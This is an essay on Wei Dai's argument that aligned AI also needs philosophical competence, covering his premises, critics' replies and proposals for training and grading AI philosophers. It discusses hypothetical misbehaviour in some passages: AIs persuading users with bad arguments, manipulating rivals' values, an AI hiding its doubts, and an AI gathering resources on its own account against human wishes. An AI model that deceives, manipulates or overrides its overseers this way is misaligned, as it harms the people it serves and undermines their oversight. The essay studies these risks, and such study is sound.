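# Wei Dai's case that AI alignment neglects metaphilosophy and philosophical competence

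## What philosophical competence is and why aligned AI would need it

AI alignment means making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend or value. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argues that this would not be enough to secure a good future, because powerful AI will force decisions that depend on unsolved philosophical questions, and people reason badly about such questions. An AI would therefore need philosophical competence as well as good intentions, but nobody can yet say precisely what that competence is.

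Dai is known for work in cryptography and digital currency and has long written about AI safety and decision theory. In June 2026, Fin Moorhouse interviewed Dai for *Could AI Help Solve Philosophy*, a podcast from the research group Forethought. One question was whether people must solve "metaphilosophy" before they can trust AIs on the long-run future.

*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (September 2023) traces Dai's interest in metaphilosophy back to a liking for science at about ten, which led at fifteen to the philosophy of science, the study of why the scientific method works. At twenty Dai thought that probability theory supplied the answer. A reasoner starts with degrees of belief that favour simpler hypotheses and revises them as evidence comes in. But puzzles remained, such as how someone should reason who may be one of several identical copies, or who has forgotten part of the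 evidence. Searching for the source of probability theory led Dai at 25 to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Dai and others made some progress there but did not finish. Decision theory seems to come from philosophers doing philosophy, so at about 35 Dai began to ask what philosophers are doing when they do it. By then there was also a practical motive, since the AIs that people build might have to do philosophy too. Ten years later Dai reported having made little progress working on the question alone.

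### Competence, belief and intelligence

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good or bad. Dai wants a normative theory of ideal philosophical reasoning, one that describes how people ought to reason, just as decision theory describes how they ought to choose, regardless of what they actually do. Philosophical competence is the ability such a theory would describe, which is to reason well about questions that no agreed method settles and to know when one cannot answer them. Someone could have this ability without the theory, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

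Most technical work on alignment aims for the narrower goal of intent alignment, which means that an AI tries to do what its user or operator wants. An AI can meet this definition even if it or its user thinks poorly.

Philosophical competence is different from having the right moral theory. A machine given the true moral theory could still be unable to work out which physical systems are conscious or how to bargain with a rival that makes threats. It might also misapply the theory without noticing. A competent reasoner may also have no settled moral theory, and Dai thinks this would be true of one today. In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*, Dai argues that every position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, rests on flawed or inconclusive arguments, so the proper attitude for now is confusion or uncertainty. But uncertainty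 alone doesn't show competence, since a person could be uncertain out of indifference. Competence depends on how the reasoner became uncertain and what the reasoner would count as a reason to change views.

General intelligence does not guarantee philosophical competence either. Dai believes that humans can build rockets and still make elementary mistakes in philosophy. In the replies to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai gives the example of Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Many professional philosophers would take both boxes, and Dai reads this as a sign that people often cannot recognise good philosophy. The example is awkward because two-boxers have serious arguments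 that no agreed procedure has refuted. Anyone who cites them as evidence of incompetence must already know which answer competent reasoning gives.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai had been making the case since the early days of the field, by Dai's own account without much success, and in February 2019 reposted a short statement of it as *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Together with two problems that Dai had described the previous December, it comes to four premises:

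1. A good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right.
2. An AI that does what people want does not settle those questions, because people reason badly about them and plausible arguments can mislead them.
3. AI may speed up technology more than it speeds up philosophy.
4. Nobody will be able to undo some of the mistakes that result.

Dai often considers a scenario in which an otherwise aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, operates during very fast change. It has to decide which alliances to join, how to modify itself, how to treat other AIs, how to respond to threats, and whether to grant a request that may go against its user's real values. It can't simply ask the user, who may not be a philosopher, and it can't reliably predict what the user would think after years of reflection.

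Dai's two problems of December 2018 were both reasons to think people would be poor guides here. One concerns AIs that mean no harm. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, and they have adversarial examples, which are inputs that produce a wrong response, either by chance or because someone tuned them to. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of the same weakness. An AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development lagged behind, or offer them pleasures that some part of their motivation cannot resist. Even an AI that sincerely tries to find out what its user most wants is in effect searching through the user's possible responses, and that search can turn up a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

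The other problem is deliberate manipulation. When many AIs have different owners, each owner can gain by using one to shift other people's values. Attackers have the advantage because it is easy to measure whether a target has come to accept some value, so an AI can learn to bring that about. A defending AI would have to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off all contact would prevent manipulation, but it would also limit one's own moral growth. People with a simple creed and no doubts can accept that because they think they have no need to grow, which gives them a further advantage over the uncertain. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades or more, judging by fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

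A sceptic may ask how a person's values could go wrong when they are themselves the standard. Dai's answer was that values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations and respond more or less at random outside it, and that nobody should mistake the random responses for what the person really wants. Dai offered this as an intuition and had no formal account of it. A more empirical objection is that explicit reasoning has served people well in surroundings very unlike those they evolved in, and lets them notice when a situation is strange. Dai granted that reflection and gut feeling can check each other. But the two sometimes err in the same direction, as Dai thought they had in cults and in Nazism, and a persuader stronger than any human would put that check under much more strain. The historical cases show that human judgment can fail badly under pressure, but both sides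 are guessing about how much pressure it can bear.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad examine arguments that cast doubt on a value by pointing to its evolutionary origin. They hold that such arguments raise difficulties for both posing and solving the alignment problem. If some of these arguments succeed, an AI that faithfully adopted the values they target would also adopt those values' defects.

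Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, challenged the claim about technology and philosophy in the replies to *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Shah pointed out that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so AI would make matters worse only if it made the gap grow faster than it would have otherwise. Shah thought the gap might even shrink. Humans are only just capable of philosophy, and other animals not at all, so there may be more room for improvement in philosophy than in engineering. Shah called these intuitions extremely fragile. Dai replied that the market demand is for technical ability and that far more money goes into technical progress than into philosophical progress, so developers responding to these incentives could produce AIs with a lower ratio of philosophical to technical ability than people have. Neither offered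 measurements, so the claim remains only a possibility.

Dai's position on irreversibility is milder than the bare premise suggests. Dai has proposed a hybrid design in which an AI takes its direction from idealised humans instead of the actual user. Such an AI might later repair a user's corrupted values, but corruption that sets in before anyone switches to the design would probably remain. Whether a mistake is permanent thus depends partly on what engineers build first and partly on the kind of mistake. Reclaiming a distant galaxy that was settled under a bad plan would be much harder than changing a person's mind again.

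### Five ways for it to go right

Dai could at first think of only three good outcomes, and other people later suggested two more. The most direct is to solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI. Dai's decades of work on probability and decision theory are a reason to doubt that anyone will manage this in time. People could instead solve metaphilosophy, so that they understood philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build an AI that works out the answers for itself. That would replace many problems with one, but metaphilosophy is itself a hard philosophical problem. The AI could also learn philosophical reasoning from people or consult simulated people, but then it may well inherit the flaws in their reasoning.

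One of the later additions is a long reflection, an idea Dai traced to an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill. Humanity would halt technological progress some time after it has AI and before it colonises space, and spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with AI help. Dai guessed the work would need at least a century. Everyone would have to keep to the halt for that long, and anyone who broke the agreement would gain by it.

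The remaining route relies on corrigible AI, which accepts correction and helps its overseers stay in control. In this scenario, enough users care about getting philosophy right for the future to be mostly good, and their AIs protect them and secure them a fair share of the universe until the philosophical questions are answered. Shah was most optimistic about this route and thought it might "just work" if overseers disliked risk and worried about their values drifting. A corrigible AI could put off any question that might corrupt its overseer until they had worked out a theory of value corruption together.

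Dai doubted that disliking risk would be enough, since a person can want to be careful and not know how. Dai also argued that competition would push companies to make their AIs obey customers, including reckless ones. If the AIs obeyed a few overseers instead, those overseers would hold tremendous power, which also corrupts. People and an AI might work out the theory together, but Dai expected the AI to be little help with metaphilosophy if people had made little progress by the time it arrived. Shah saw no argument for that claim and called it a crux. When Shah asked whether corrigibility was at least the most promising route to work on, Dai deferred the question. Dai was fine with people working on it but objected to praise strong enough to discourage them from exploring other routes, which Shah found reasonable.

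Another commenter objected that lists of the only possible ways to do something usually reveal a lack of imagination. Dai replied that these were only the ways people had come up with so far. If people search for some time and every plausible approach looks hard, that is some evidence that the problem is hard, though the evidence is weak when few people have searched.

### An illustration: the question of digital minds

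In a hypothetical case, a government asks its obedient, technically brilliant AI whether to permanently commit most of the resources within reach to creating digital minds. These are beings that run as software and are supposed to be conscious.

If the AI simply answers yes, it has taken a view on whether software can be conscious, whether it is good to create happy beings or only to make existing ones happy, and how a vast number of small goods compares with a few large ones. It will have picked up these views from human writing, where all of them are disputed, or from people who rewarded the answers they liked. If the software feels nothing, the government will have filled its part of the galaxy with machinery that benefits nobody, even if the engineering is flawless, and perhaps no instrument will ever detect the mistake.

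No official has ever faced such a choice, so deferring to them, as intent alignment seems to recommend, may be less safe than it looks. Their intuitions about population come from families, towns and national budgets, and their answer may depend a good deal on whether the AI describes a trillion happy lives or a trillion running programs. The AI would then carry out that answer, making a guess permanent. If it instead tried to work out what the officials would conclude after a thousand years of thought, it would need much of the philosophical competence it lacks.

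An AI that helps the officials think and gives them arguments, as perhaps it should, can persuade them as well with bad arguments as with good ones. If it can detect only whether they come to agree, it will get better at persuading them. The officials will then agree sincerely, and anyone who checks whether the AI did what its users wanted will find that it did.

A competent adviser would see that it could not answer, tell the officials so, and look for a course that kept the choice open. But Dai noted that an AI that is too cautious about consulting its user may fail to act, or settle for a long run of poor choices that merely seem safe. The case also depends on the words "for good". Without them, the officials could try the scheme, learn something and change course, which would remove most of the danger.

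A philosophically competent AI might not be very obedient. In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*, Dai argues that an AI with proper uncertainty about metaethics must take seriously the possibility of an objective morality, so it cannot be sure that serving humans is right when the two conflict. A competent person in that position would gather generally useful resources, avoid moral catastrophes and wait until the questions were solved. A competent AI might do the same on its own account. Alignment training could suppress this reasoning by pushing the AI to believe firmly that there is no objective morality, to profess uncertainty without applying it to its own values, or to hide its doubts. Dai called the argument recent and was unsure how far to trust it. The argument also assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its motives.

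One reader proposed dividing the work among systems that do philosophical research but have no self to apply it to, systems that plan on behalf of people and institutions, and systems that only follow instructions. This may well ease the conflict, but somebody, human or machine, would still have to make the philosophical judgment of which research results are good enough to act on. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes the opposite approach and would give most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, once they are aligned, coherent and well-tested. Dai's difficulty also applies to that testing, because a test of philosophical judgment needs someone who can grade the answers.

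### Whether the future needs full answers, or right ones

William_S, a commenter on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, suggested that it might be fairly easy to solve philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future, even if the best possible future is out of reach. Dai conceded that there is a significant chance of being this lucky. For instance, part of the worry is that humanity might be able to influence universes larger or richer than this one and waste the opportunity through ignorance. If such influence is impossible or not worth having, nothing is lost by leaving that problem unsolved. But Dai added that someone who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe should not count on luck. William_S, who would call a future good if human descendants lived happily in it, accepted the argument as a reason for more effort, but not as proof that things will go badly without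 great progress in philosophy.

Physics offers some support for the hopeful side. Another commenter recalled that Soviet physicists rejected quantum field theory for years because of a mathematical defect called the Landau pole. Physicists elsewhere found ways to calculate around it, and the resulting theory of electricity and light became the most precise in science while remaining mathematically inconsistent. Alignment might similarly make adequate progress with its foundations unfinished. But the physicists could confirm by experiment that their workaround succeeded, and nobody has a comparable test for consciousness in digital minds.

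William_S's point is strongest against the exotic part of Dai's case, which concerns other universes, and weaker against the two problems from 2018. If an AI talks people out of their values, whether by accident or on a rival's orders, they may fail to keep even a modest good future. Dai asked William_S about both problems in reply.

Connor Leahy, who was running an AI safety company at the time, raised a deeper objection in response to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He suggested that people may simply be making things up from their assumptions and surroundings, and that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Dai had also considered this idea and wished more people would study it.

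If it is true, it does not obviously remove the problem. Another commenter argued that it would make the work harder to leave to machines. People can hope that a cleverer agent will find the correct answer to a question that has one, but if there is none, they have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they delegate to agents smarter than themselves. Leahy thought this not unreasonable, and concluded that the practical task was to gain time and improve global coordination.

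The reply keeps Dai's case urgent but changes what it is about. Dai wants a theory of ideal reasoning that would convince people because they believed it to be correct. If there is no correct method, a civilisation that adopted a strange philosophy under the influence of its machines would not have made an error like one in a faulty proof, but its members could still complain that they never chose it. Leahy still thought that philosophy can be better or worse. In his view it can be good in the way that a method for training neural networks is good, by solving the problems that people care about. That standard works as long as what people care about stays the same while they apply it, but both of the problems Dai described in 2018 involve AIs that change what people care about.

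## Whether AI will become good at philosophy without special effort

Dai's argument would be much less urgent if AIs became good at philosophy simply as developers made them more capable in fields like mathematics, programming and science. Dai doubts this will happen, mainly because nobody understands how people do philosophy, which makes it hard to teach and check.

### Why people can do philosophy at all

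In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai asked why humans evolved any talent for philosophy. The history of probability clearly shows that they have some. People once had no concept of probability. They went on to study gambles and expected value, then worked out rules for holding and revising uncertain beliefs, and later began to find faults in those rules. Foragers and farmers had no obvious use for any of this, and evolution does not select traits for their future usefulness.

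Dai's example of a mind without the talent was a machine that maximises its expected utility and starts from a "universal prior", which assigns a fixed probability to every world that a computer could simulate. If the real world is not among them, the machine gives that possibility a probability of zero. Bayes' rule revises a probability by multiplying it, so zero stays zero whatever the machine observes. The machine could be highly intelligent and still never recognise that its starting assumptions were wrong.

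Dai offered three possible explanations for humans' philosophical ability. Almost any mind might have it, with utility maximisers as odd exceptions, in which case advanced AIs should have it too. Evolution might have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else. Whether AIs gain it would then depend largely on whether training selects for the same underlying thing. Or humans might just have been lucky, in which case developers would have no reason to expect the same luck with AI. Dai could not tell which explanation was right.

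Bentham's Bulldog finds the same history encouraging in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for Forethought. Evolution selected for reproduction, not correct views on Newcomb's problem, yet it produced people who know some philosophy, so developers who aim directly at clear thinking should do better. Today's language models also differ from the machine in Dai's example because they learn from human writing, which includes criticism of the universal prior. They may have picked up some of the writers' ability. How much they can pick up depends on how much of philosophical reasoning people write down.

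### Copying philosophers or understanding them

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (February 2019), Dai tried several descriptions of what philosophers do, starting with the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions for which they have no established method. Such questions, like whether insects deserve moral concern, often arise when people apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on such cases, but a person can notice that something is off, feel confused, and sometimes reason to a principled answer. Dai suspected that this kind of reasoning might work on any problem, but very slowly. That would explain why people have used it mostly to find faster methods, such as science and logic, which they then apply to individual problems.

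A mathematical dispute ends when someone produces a proof that others can check, but a philosophical one may need any number of rounds of argument and counterargument. Dai compared philosophy to a kind of computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit its earlier output. It solves a problem if, after some step T, the output is correct and never changes again, but nobody watching can tell whether T has passed. Philosophers may likewise already have the right answer to some question without being able to know that no further objection is coming. One commenter pointed out that the theory of knowledge as justified true belief stood for about 2,300 years before Edmund Gettier found counterexamples.

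Another commenter rejected this picture, arguing that philosophers are good at asking questions and at identifying parts that a science could answer, but bad at finding answers themselves. On that view, an AI that was excellent at philosophy would mostly improve the questions. People would still need another way to settle the questions that no science can take over, which may include many of those Dai worries about.

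Training an AI on what philosophers have written might miss some of what they do. Dai divided their work into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing as a result, so that they later propose and accept different things. Machine learning might capture the evaluating fairly well, and a developer could then have a computer search for the arguments that the trained model rates highest. But this leaves out the other two activities, because there are too few examples of people coming up with new ideas to learn from, and nobody can observe the changes inside a philosopher's head. Journal articles seldom record why their authors stopped finding a rival argument convincing.

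Dai gave this approach some chance of working, but saw no way to know whether it had worked. A copy could match human philosophers on every known question and diverge from them on later ones. Dai therefore wanted people to solve metaphilosophy first and build the AI on that understanding, which Dai called a "white-box" solution.

A commenter proposed an intermediate approach in which researchers would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning, compare them with examples of human reasoning kept out of the training data, and gain confidence if the models kept rating one another's answers acceptable. Dai replied that there may be whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody would know to test the models on them. Dai considered this approach much riskier than letting the best researchers and philosophers work in a safe environment without time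 pressure.

The white-box route is also difficult, another commenter argued, because anyone who is confident that some computation would solve a hard philosophical problem must already know a good deal about that problem. Metaphilosophy would then have to wait for substantial progress in ordinary philosophy. Dai thought that a class of problems can be easier to understand than one of its members. For example, a programmer can give an AI a good general theory of decisions without understanding each complex decision it will face. That may be true of decisions, but people arrived at decision theory only after long work on particular puzzles.

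### What science and mathematics have that philosophy lacks

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is one science among others. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an April 2026 post, considers what this would mean for AI. On Williamson's view, philosophers seek knowledge just as mathematicians do, and their methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another. Philosophy also advances in small steps, through the work of thousands of researchers rather than a few visionaries. If he is right, an AI that can do research in physics and mathematics should be able to do philosophy too, and developers could set many copies to work on small parts of a problem. The post's author still thought Dai was more likely to be right, but without much confidence.

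Dai replied by asking why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well. Science has an idealised formal model in Solomonoff induction, which predicts the next observation using every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. It gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that simpler explanations count for more. In mathematics, logic defines which steps of reasoning are valid, and set theory supplies a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly everything else. Dai called these models very far from perfect but saw nothing remotely like them for philosophy. In Dai's view, a better understanding of mathematics and science has allowed people to formalise them, make faster progress in them, and make AIs better at them.

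The last of these claims is the weakest. No computer can run Solomonoff induction in full, and developers can train an AI on scientific problems without it. They mainly need answers they can check, such as a program that passes its tests or a prediction that comes true. Philosophy's lack of a formal model may therefore matter less than its lack of a way to check answers. The optimistic conclusion still doesn't follow, because an AI could use scientific methods on a philosophical question without getting the feedback a scientist gets. One commenter agreed with Williamson that philosophy should be able to proceed like any other science, but thought it unusually easy to get stuck in wrong answers in philosophy, because contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics and observations often don't reveal mistakes.

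Dai had made a similar point about feedback in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024). Image generators of the time produced attractive landscapes but drew hands with four or six fingers. Dai thought several causes of the problem with hands also applied to philosophy, while the things that made hands fixable did not.

| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good training examples are scarce | Yes | Yes |
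| Much of the available material is unhelpful | Yes | Yes |
| The subject is a small share of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| People can easily produce more good examples | Yes | No |
| People understand the principles involved | Yes | No |
| People can easily recognise mistakes | Yes | No |

A commenter named Wentworth suspected that the landscapes were just as faulty as the hands and that people simply notice errors in hands more. Dai answered that the image generators' skills were still uneven compared with those of human artists, since nobody who could paint such landscapes would draw hands that badly. If Wentworth was right, the comparison is more worrying, because readers may overlook errors in philosophy just as viewers overlook errors in landscapes.

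### Whether competence will come by default

Another commenter on the same post asked why developers should not expect AI to become good at philosophy with little special effort, by training it on the existing literature and having people rate its answers. The commenter argued that if the results were poor, people would notice and would not hand over power to the AI, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter granted that people may not know how to judge philosophy, but saw the same problem in other fields, since an AI can also propose bad economic policies that look good. It therefore seemed more productive to the commenter to work on the general problem of rewarding answers that are actually good.

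Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. Dai also expected that the wider effort to have AIs help align their more powerful successors would fail if nobody solved philosophical competence in time. Dai was unsure about many of the commenter's other questions, and thought that this uncertainty itself left a lot of room for risk. The comparison with mathematicians doesn't support the commenter's argument much, because people can tell that an AI is bad at mathematics only because they can check its proofs.

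In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs' philosophical ability. He works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. Like Dai, he sees philosophy as the way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. He expects advanced enough AIs to be able to do this in ways that people would endorse, since an AI that is better than humans at everything is by definition better at this. He worries more about whether an AI will be disposed to do it. There may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept such as manipulation, only ways that people would accept on reflection, and an AI could know exactly how people would reason but still reason differently.

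The argument from definition applies only to an AI that already surpasses people in every field. Dai's reply to the essay was about the period before that, when AIs might be more competent than people in most areas but have a poor or distorted grasp of philosophy. He thought it would probably be too late to pause by then. Carlsmith partly agrees, noting that developers may need philosophical ability early and may have to invest in it specially. He would first build AIs that don't go rogue and then use them to help with the more delicate philosophical work. But he worries that the problem of manipulation can't be postponed, because the AIs that help with that work will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

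Dai also objected to making human-like philosophy the target, because people disagree so much that a large part of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, and Dai found neither acceptable. Carlsmith had compared the question of whose philosophy to use with the familiar question of whose values an AI should serve, which is a fair comparison but doesn't answer either question.

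Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that the world could build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60%, and adds that AIs that fell short would probably still come closer to the answers than people do. This estimate is about whether such AIs are possible in principle, at any date, so it does not settle Dai's question of whether AIs will become competent soon enough and without special effort. Bentham's Bulldog thinks competence by default could go either way. Reflection might make an AI's beliefs consistent with one another but leave a bad starting point in place.

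### Grading philosophy better than one's own

If AI does not become good at philosophy by default, someone has to train it to be, and that training requires grades. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that human philosophers first grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, trying not to favour conclusions they share. Developers would use the grades to produce an AI somewhat better at philosophy than its graders. That AI would grade the next generation, and each later generation would grade its successor.

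At every step, the graders have to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is normal, since people can see that the philosopher Derek Parfit's work is very good without being able to match it. But Parfit's human readers could follow his arguments once he had made them. An AI much better at philosophy than its graders might offer arguments they can't follow, and the graders could then reward only how convincing those arguments seemed. Dai similarly argues, in his reply to Carlsmith, that human evaluations do not seem safe when something superhuman is optimising against them.

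Errors could also build up from one round to the next. If each round had a 95% chance of raising real competence and the rounds were independent, ten in a row would all succeed only about 60% of the time. In practice the rounds would not be independent, because each AI could inherit its grader's mistakes. In an interview with Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

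Even if graders recognised philosophical skill perfectly, the AI they trained might not reach the truth. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian, so AIs could become more skilled while reaching different conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that enough competence will show that some moral theories are true, as enough competence in biology shows that evolution is true. Biologists, however, had fossils and living species to study. Bentham's Bulldog would also train several AIs and trust them where they agree. Their agreement is good evidence if they would have disagreed when wrong, but AIs that learned from the same books may well make the same mistakes.

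Carl Shulman's plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising, avoids grading philosophy at all:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another might care more about simplicity than about fitting the data.
2. They test the AIs in verifiable domains, where an agreed procedure can check the answers, such as mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
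3. They put philosophical questions to whichever AIs did best and trust the answers, perhaps combining several of them.

The plan assumes that good ways of reasoning carry over from one kind of question to the other. Dai had doubted this in 2023, finding it suspicious that the same AI-based methods should happen to work equally well for science and philosophy when people's own methods in the two look so different. Election forecasts may also fail to show which AI is right about morality, since two AIs could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether it is wrong to harm one person to help many. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that success in morality may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and hopes that superintelligent AIs would at least be free of common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem. Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to see what could provide assurance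 if even this plan fails.

Carlsmith explains why the usual ways of dealing with answers that can't be checked directly work poorly in philosophy. Nobody can check a forecast about 2040 today, but researchers can grade an AI on shorter-term or older forecasts and learn something about how it reasons. In ethics, they never get outcomes to grade against. They can see when philosophers agree, but the consensus may be wrong. Carlsmith proposes collecting good examples of people applying a concept to a new case and developing tools for inspecting how an AI reaches its answers. Such tools could expose an AI that reasons in one way and reports another. They would help less with a sincere mistake, because the inspector has to know what good reasoning looks like to spot it.

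Tests of current models meet the same obstacle. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's, some with an uncontroversial answer and some on which decision theorists disagree. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to favour evidential decision theory, which recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Their skill may have led them to the better theory, or they may have absorbed a common opinion along with the skill, and the scores are not enough to tell which. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students, but this is a personal impression, not a trial result. Some academic philosophers openly use AI in their research, a practice that the philosopher Kaufman (2026) criticises. They evidently find it useful, but an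 AI can be useful without having good philosophical judgment of its own.

### The risks of raising the skill

Training AIs to be better philosophers may make them more powerful in other ways. Carlsmith recommends training in related skills such as logic, mathematics, forecasting and creative work, and improving at all of these would probably make an AI better at developing technology too. Dai worries that philosophical ability will fall behind technical ability, and training that raised both equally would not narrow the gap. Dai accepts that philosophical competence in AIs could do harm as well as good. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* would prefer an AI with no capacity for philosophy, fearing that an AI with that capacity might reach alien conclusions, such as that insects matter more than humans. But an AI without it would still have to act on some view of insects if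 it managed farmland, possibly one that nobody had examined.

Progress could also make people feel safer than they are. In the reply to Carlsmith, Dai warned that an AI may look philosophically competent but lack important parts of what human philosophers do. People might then trust it with decisions they would have kept from an obviously poor reasoner. Dai later saw one narrow way to avoid this, which is for the AIs to realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand that this is a reason to stop or pause. Dai expected them to lack this strategic judgment too, but thought that might be somewhat easier to fix.

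Dai still supports the research, provided the people doing it are frank about its chances. In the shortform posts, Dai worried that a movement to solve such problems would make people more overconfident unless it acknowledged early on that they may be unsolvable in time without a long pause. Dai was just as guarded about *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* in 2019, denying any expectation of a solution before human-level general AI and describing the work as a small chance of a high return. Dai thought someone had to attempt it, if only to produce evidence that the problem is hard, because Dai knew of no other way to persuade people to accept a sacrifice as large as halting technological progress. Even so, Dai did not expect that evidence to be very persuasive.

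## The case for bringing philosophers into alignment work

If developers can't count on AIs to become good at philosophy unaided, philosophers are the obvious people to ask for help, but few worked on alignment in 2019. In *Ask Me Anything!*, MacAskill (2019) took questions on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and Dai asked why so few philosophers were involved. Dai knew of one philosophy doctoral student working directly on technical alignment research, and of Nick Bostrom, who occasionally published something relevant. Dai also thought it was a waste that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, was encouraging people with a philosophy background to go into journalism or technology policy.

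Later the same day, Dai thought of another explanation, that philosophers might not know alignment had problems for them to work on. Dai listed the problems that had come up in Dai's own thinking and soon moved the list to a forum for alignment researchers, under the title *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*.

### The problems on the list

Dai listed decision theory first, including both standard debates, such as the one over Newcomb's problem, and questions that matter more for programs than for people. One such question is when two AIs should cooperate if they can read each other's code before making a deal. Dai also asked how an AI should reason about distant superintelligences that it can never contact.

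On ethics at infinite or astronomical scale, Dai asked whether people, or their AI, should care much more about a universe that can run many more computations. A related question is whether a benefit counts for less if it is far away in space or time.

The heading on fair distribution concerns the wealth that advanced AI might produce. That wealth could go equally to everyone now alive, or to people in proportion to the AI services they can afford. Both rules leave out past and future people.

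Even a fair division might turn out badly if the recipients reason poorly about what to do with their shares. Dai therefore asked whether "metaphilosophical paternalism" is needed, which would limit how far people could act on their own philosophical reasoning, for their own good. A paternalist might, for instance, withhold someone's share until they could reason well enough about digital minds not to waste it on machines that feel nothing. But without a standard for better reasoning, the paternalist could be imposing a different mistake.

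Dai addressed that standard under the heading of metaphilosophy, where he asked what correct philosophical reasoning is and how to specify it in an AI design. Under a separate heading on forecasting, he asked whether a given AI technology or safety proposal would speed up philosophy more or less than it would speed up everything else.

Dai also asked how to combine preferences, both among an AI's users and between two AIs that want to merge. One reader asked why the AIs wouldn't just merge however they liked. Dai replied that the question was mostly about how people should program AIs to merge, but added that under some safety schemes, an AI that is unsure about something important asks its user, who would then need an answer too.

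Normativity is whatever makes it true that someone ought to do or believe something. Dai asked about its nature and whether developers must ensure that an advanced AI understands it well enough.

The last heading, "metaethical policing", means checking alignment proposals for unstated assumptions about morality. For example, a proposal to have an AI work out what its user would want after long reflection, and then do it, seems to assume that only the user's considered wishes make an outcome good. If some moral truths hold whatever anyone wants, the AI could work as designed and still do wrong. Dai wanted philosophers to find such assumptions, work out what each proposal would lead to if they were false, and encourage designs that turn out well whichever metaethical theory is true. Dai thought alignment researchers had become careful about trusting their own moral theories, but not always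 about trusting their metaethical ideas. In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*, Dai adds that people probably can't do alignment research well without a correct account of what values are, which nobody yet has.

### Familiar questions and closed ones

MacAskill replied that philosophers were already working on much of the list. He thought that there were few philosophers to begin with, that most were busy with existing projects, and that those in effective altruism probably felt better suited to global priorities research. He also guessed, from one or two brief impressions, that philosophers doubted the value of the more theoretical approach to AI safety and expected to need a year of machine learning before they could contribute. His other answers that week suggest a further reason. He had recently lowered his estimate of existential risk this century, meaning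 human extinction or permanent ruin, from about 20% to less than 1%, and anyone who shared that view had little reason to change fields quickly.

A commenter on the list objected more harshly that some of its questions are closed. The commenter said most philosophers with a scientific view of the world have concluded that life has no inherent purpose and that no argument could rigorously prove an ethical theory correct, so asking people to keep digging there only produces "sad miners". The commenter was more hopeful about other questions, where the general answer is disappointing but work on parts of the problem can still be useful.

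| Heading | Did MacAskill call it mainstream philosophy? | The commenter's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Yes | Fruitful in parts |
| Infinite and astronomical ethics | Yes | Unsure |
| Fair distribution | Yes | Closed as philosophy, fruitful as policy analysis |
| Metaphilosophical paternalism | Yes, as paternalism | None |
| Metaphilosophy | Yes | Closed |
| Forecasting philosophical progress | No | Fruitful as policy analysis |
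| Combining preferences | No | None |
| Normativity | Yes | Closed |
| Metaethical policing | No, but he wanted more of it | Unsure |

The commenter offered no evidence about what most philosophers believe. The claim that no ethical theory could ever be proved is itself a metaethical position, the kind of assumption Dai wanted philosophers to examine. Even if it is true, developers still have to decide what their AIs should do.

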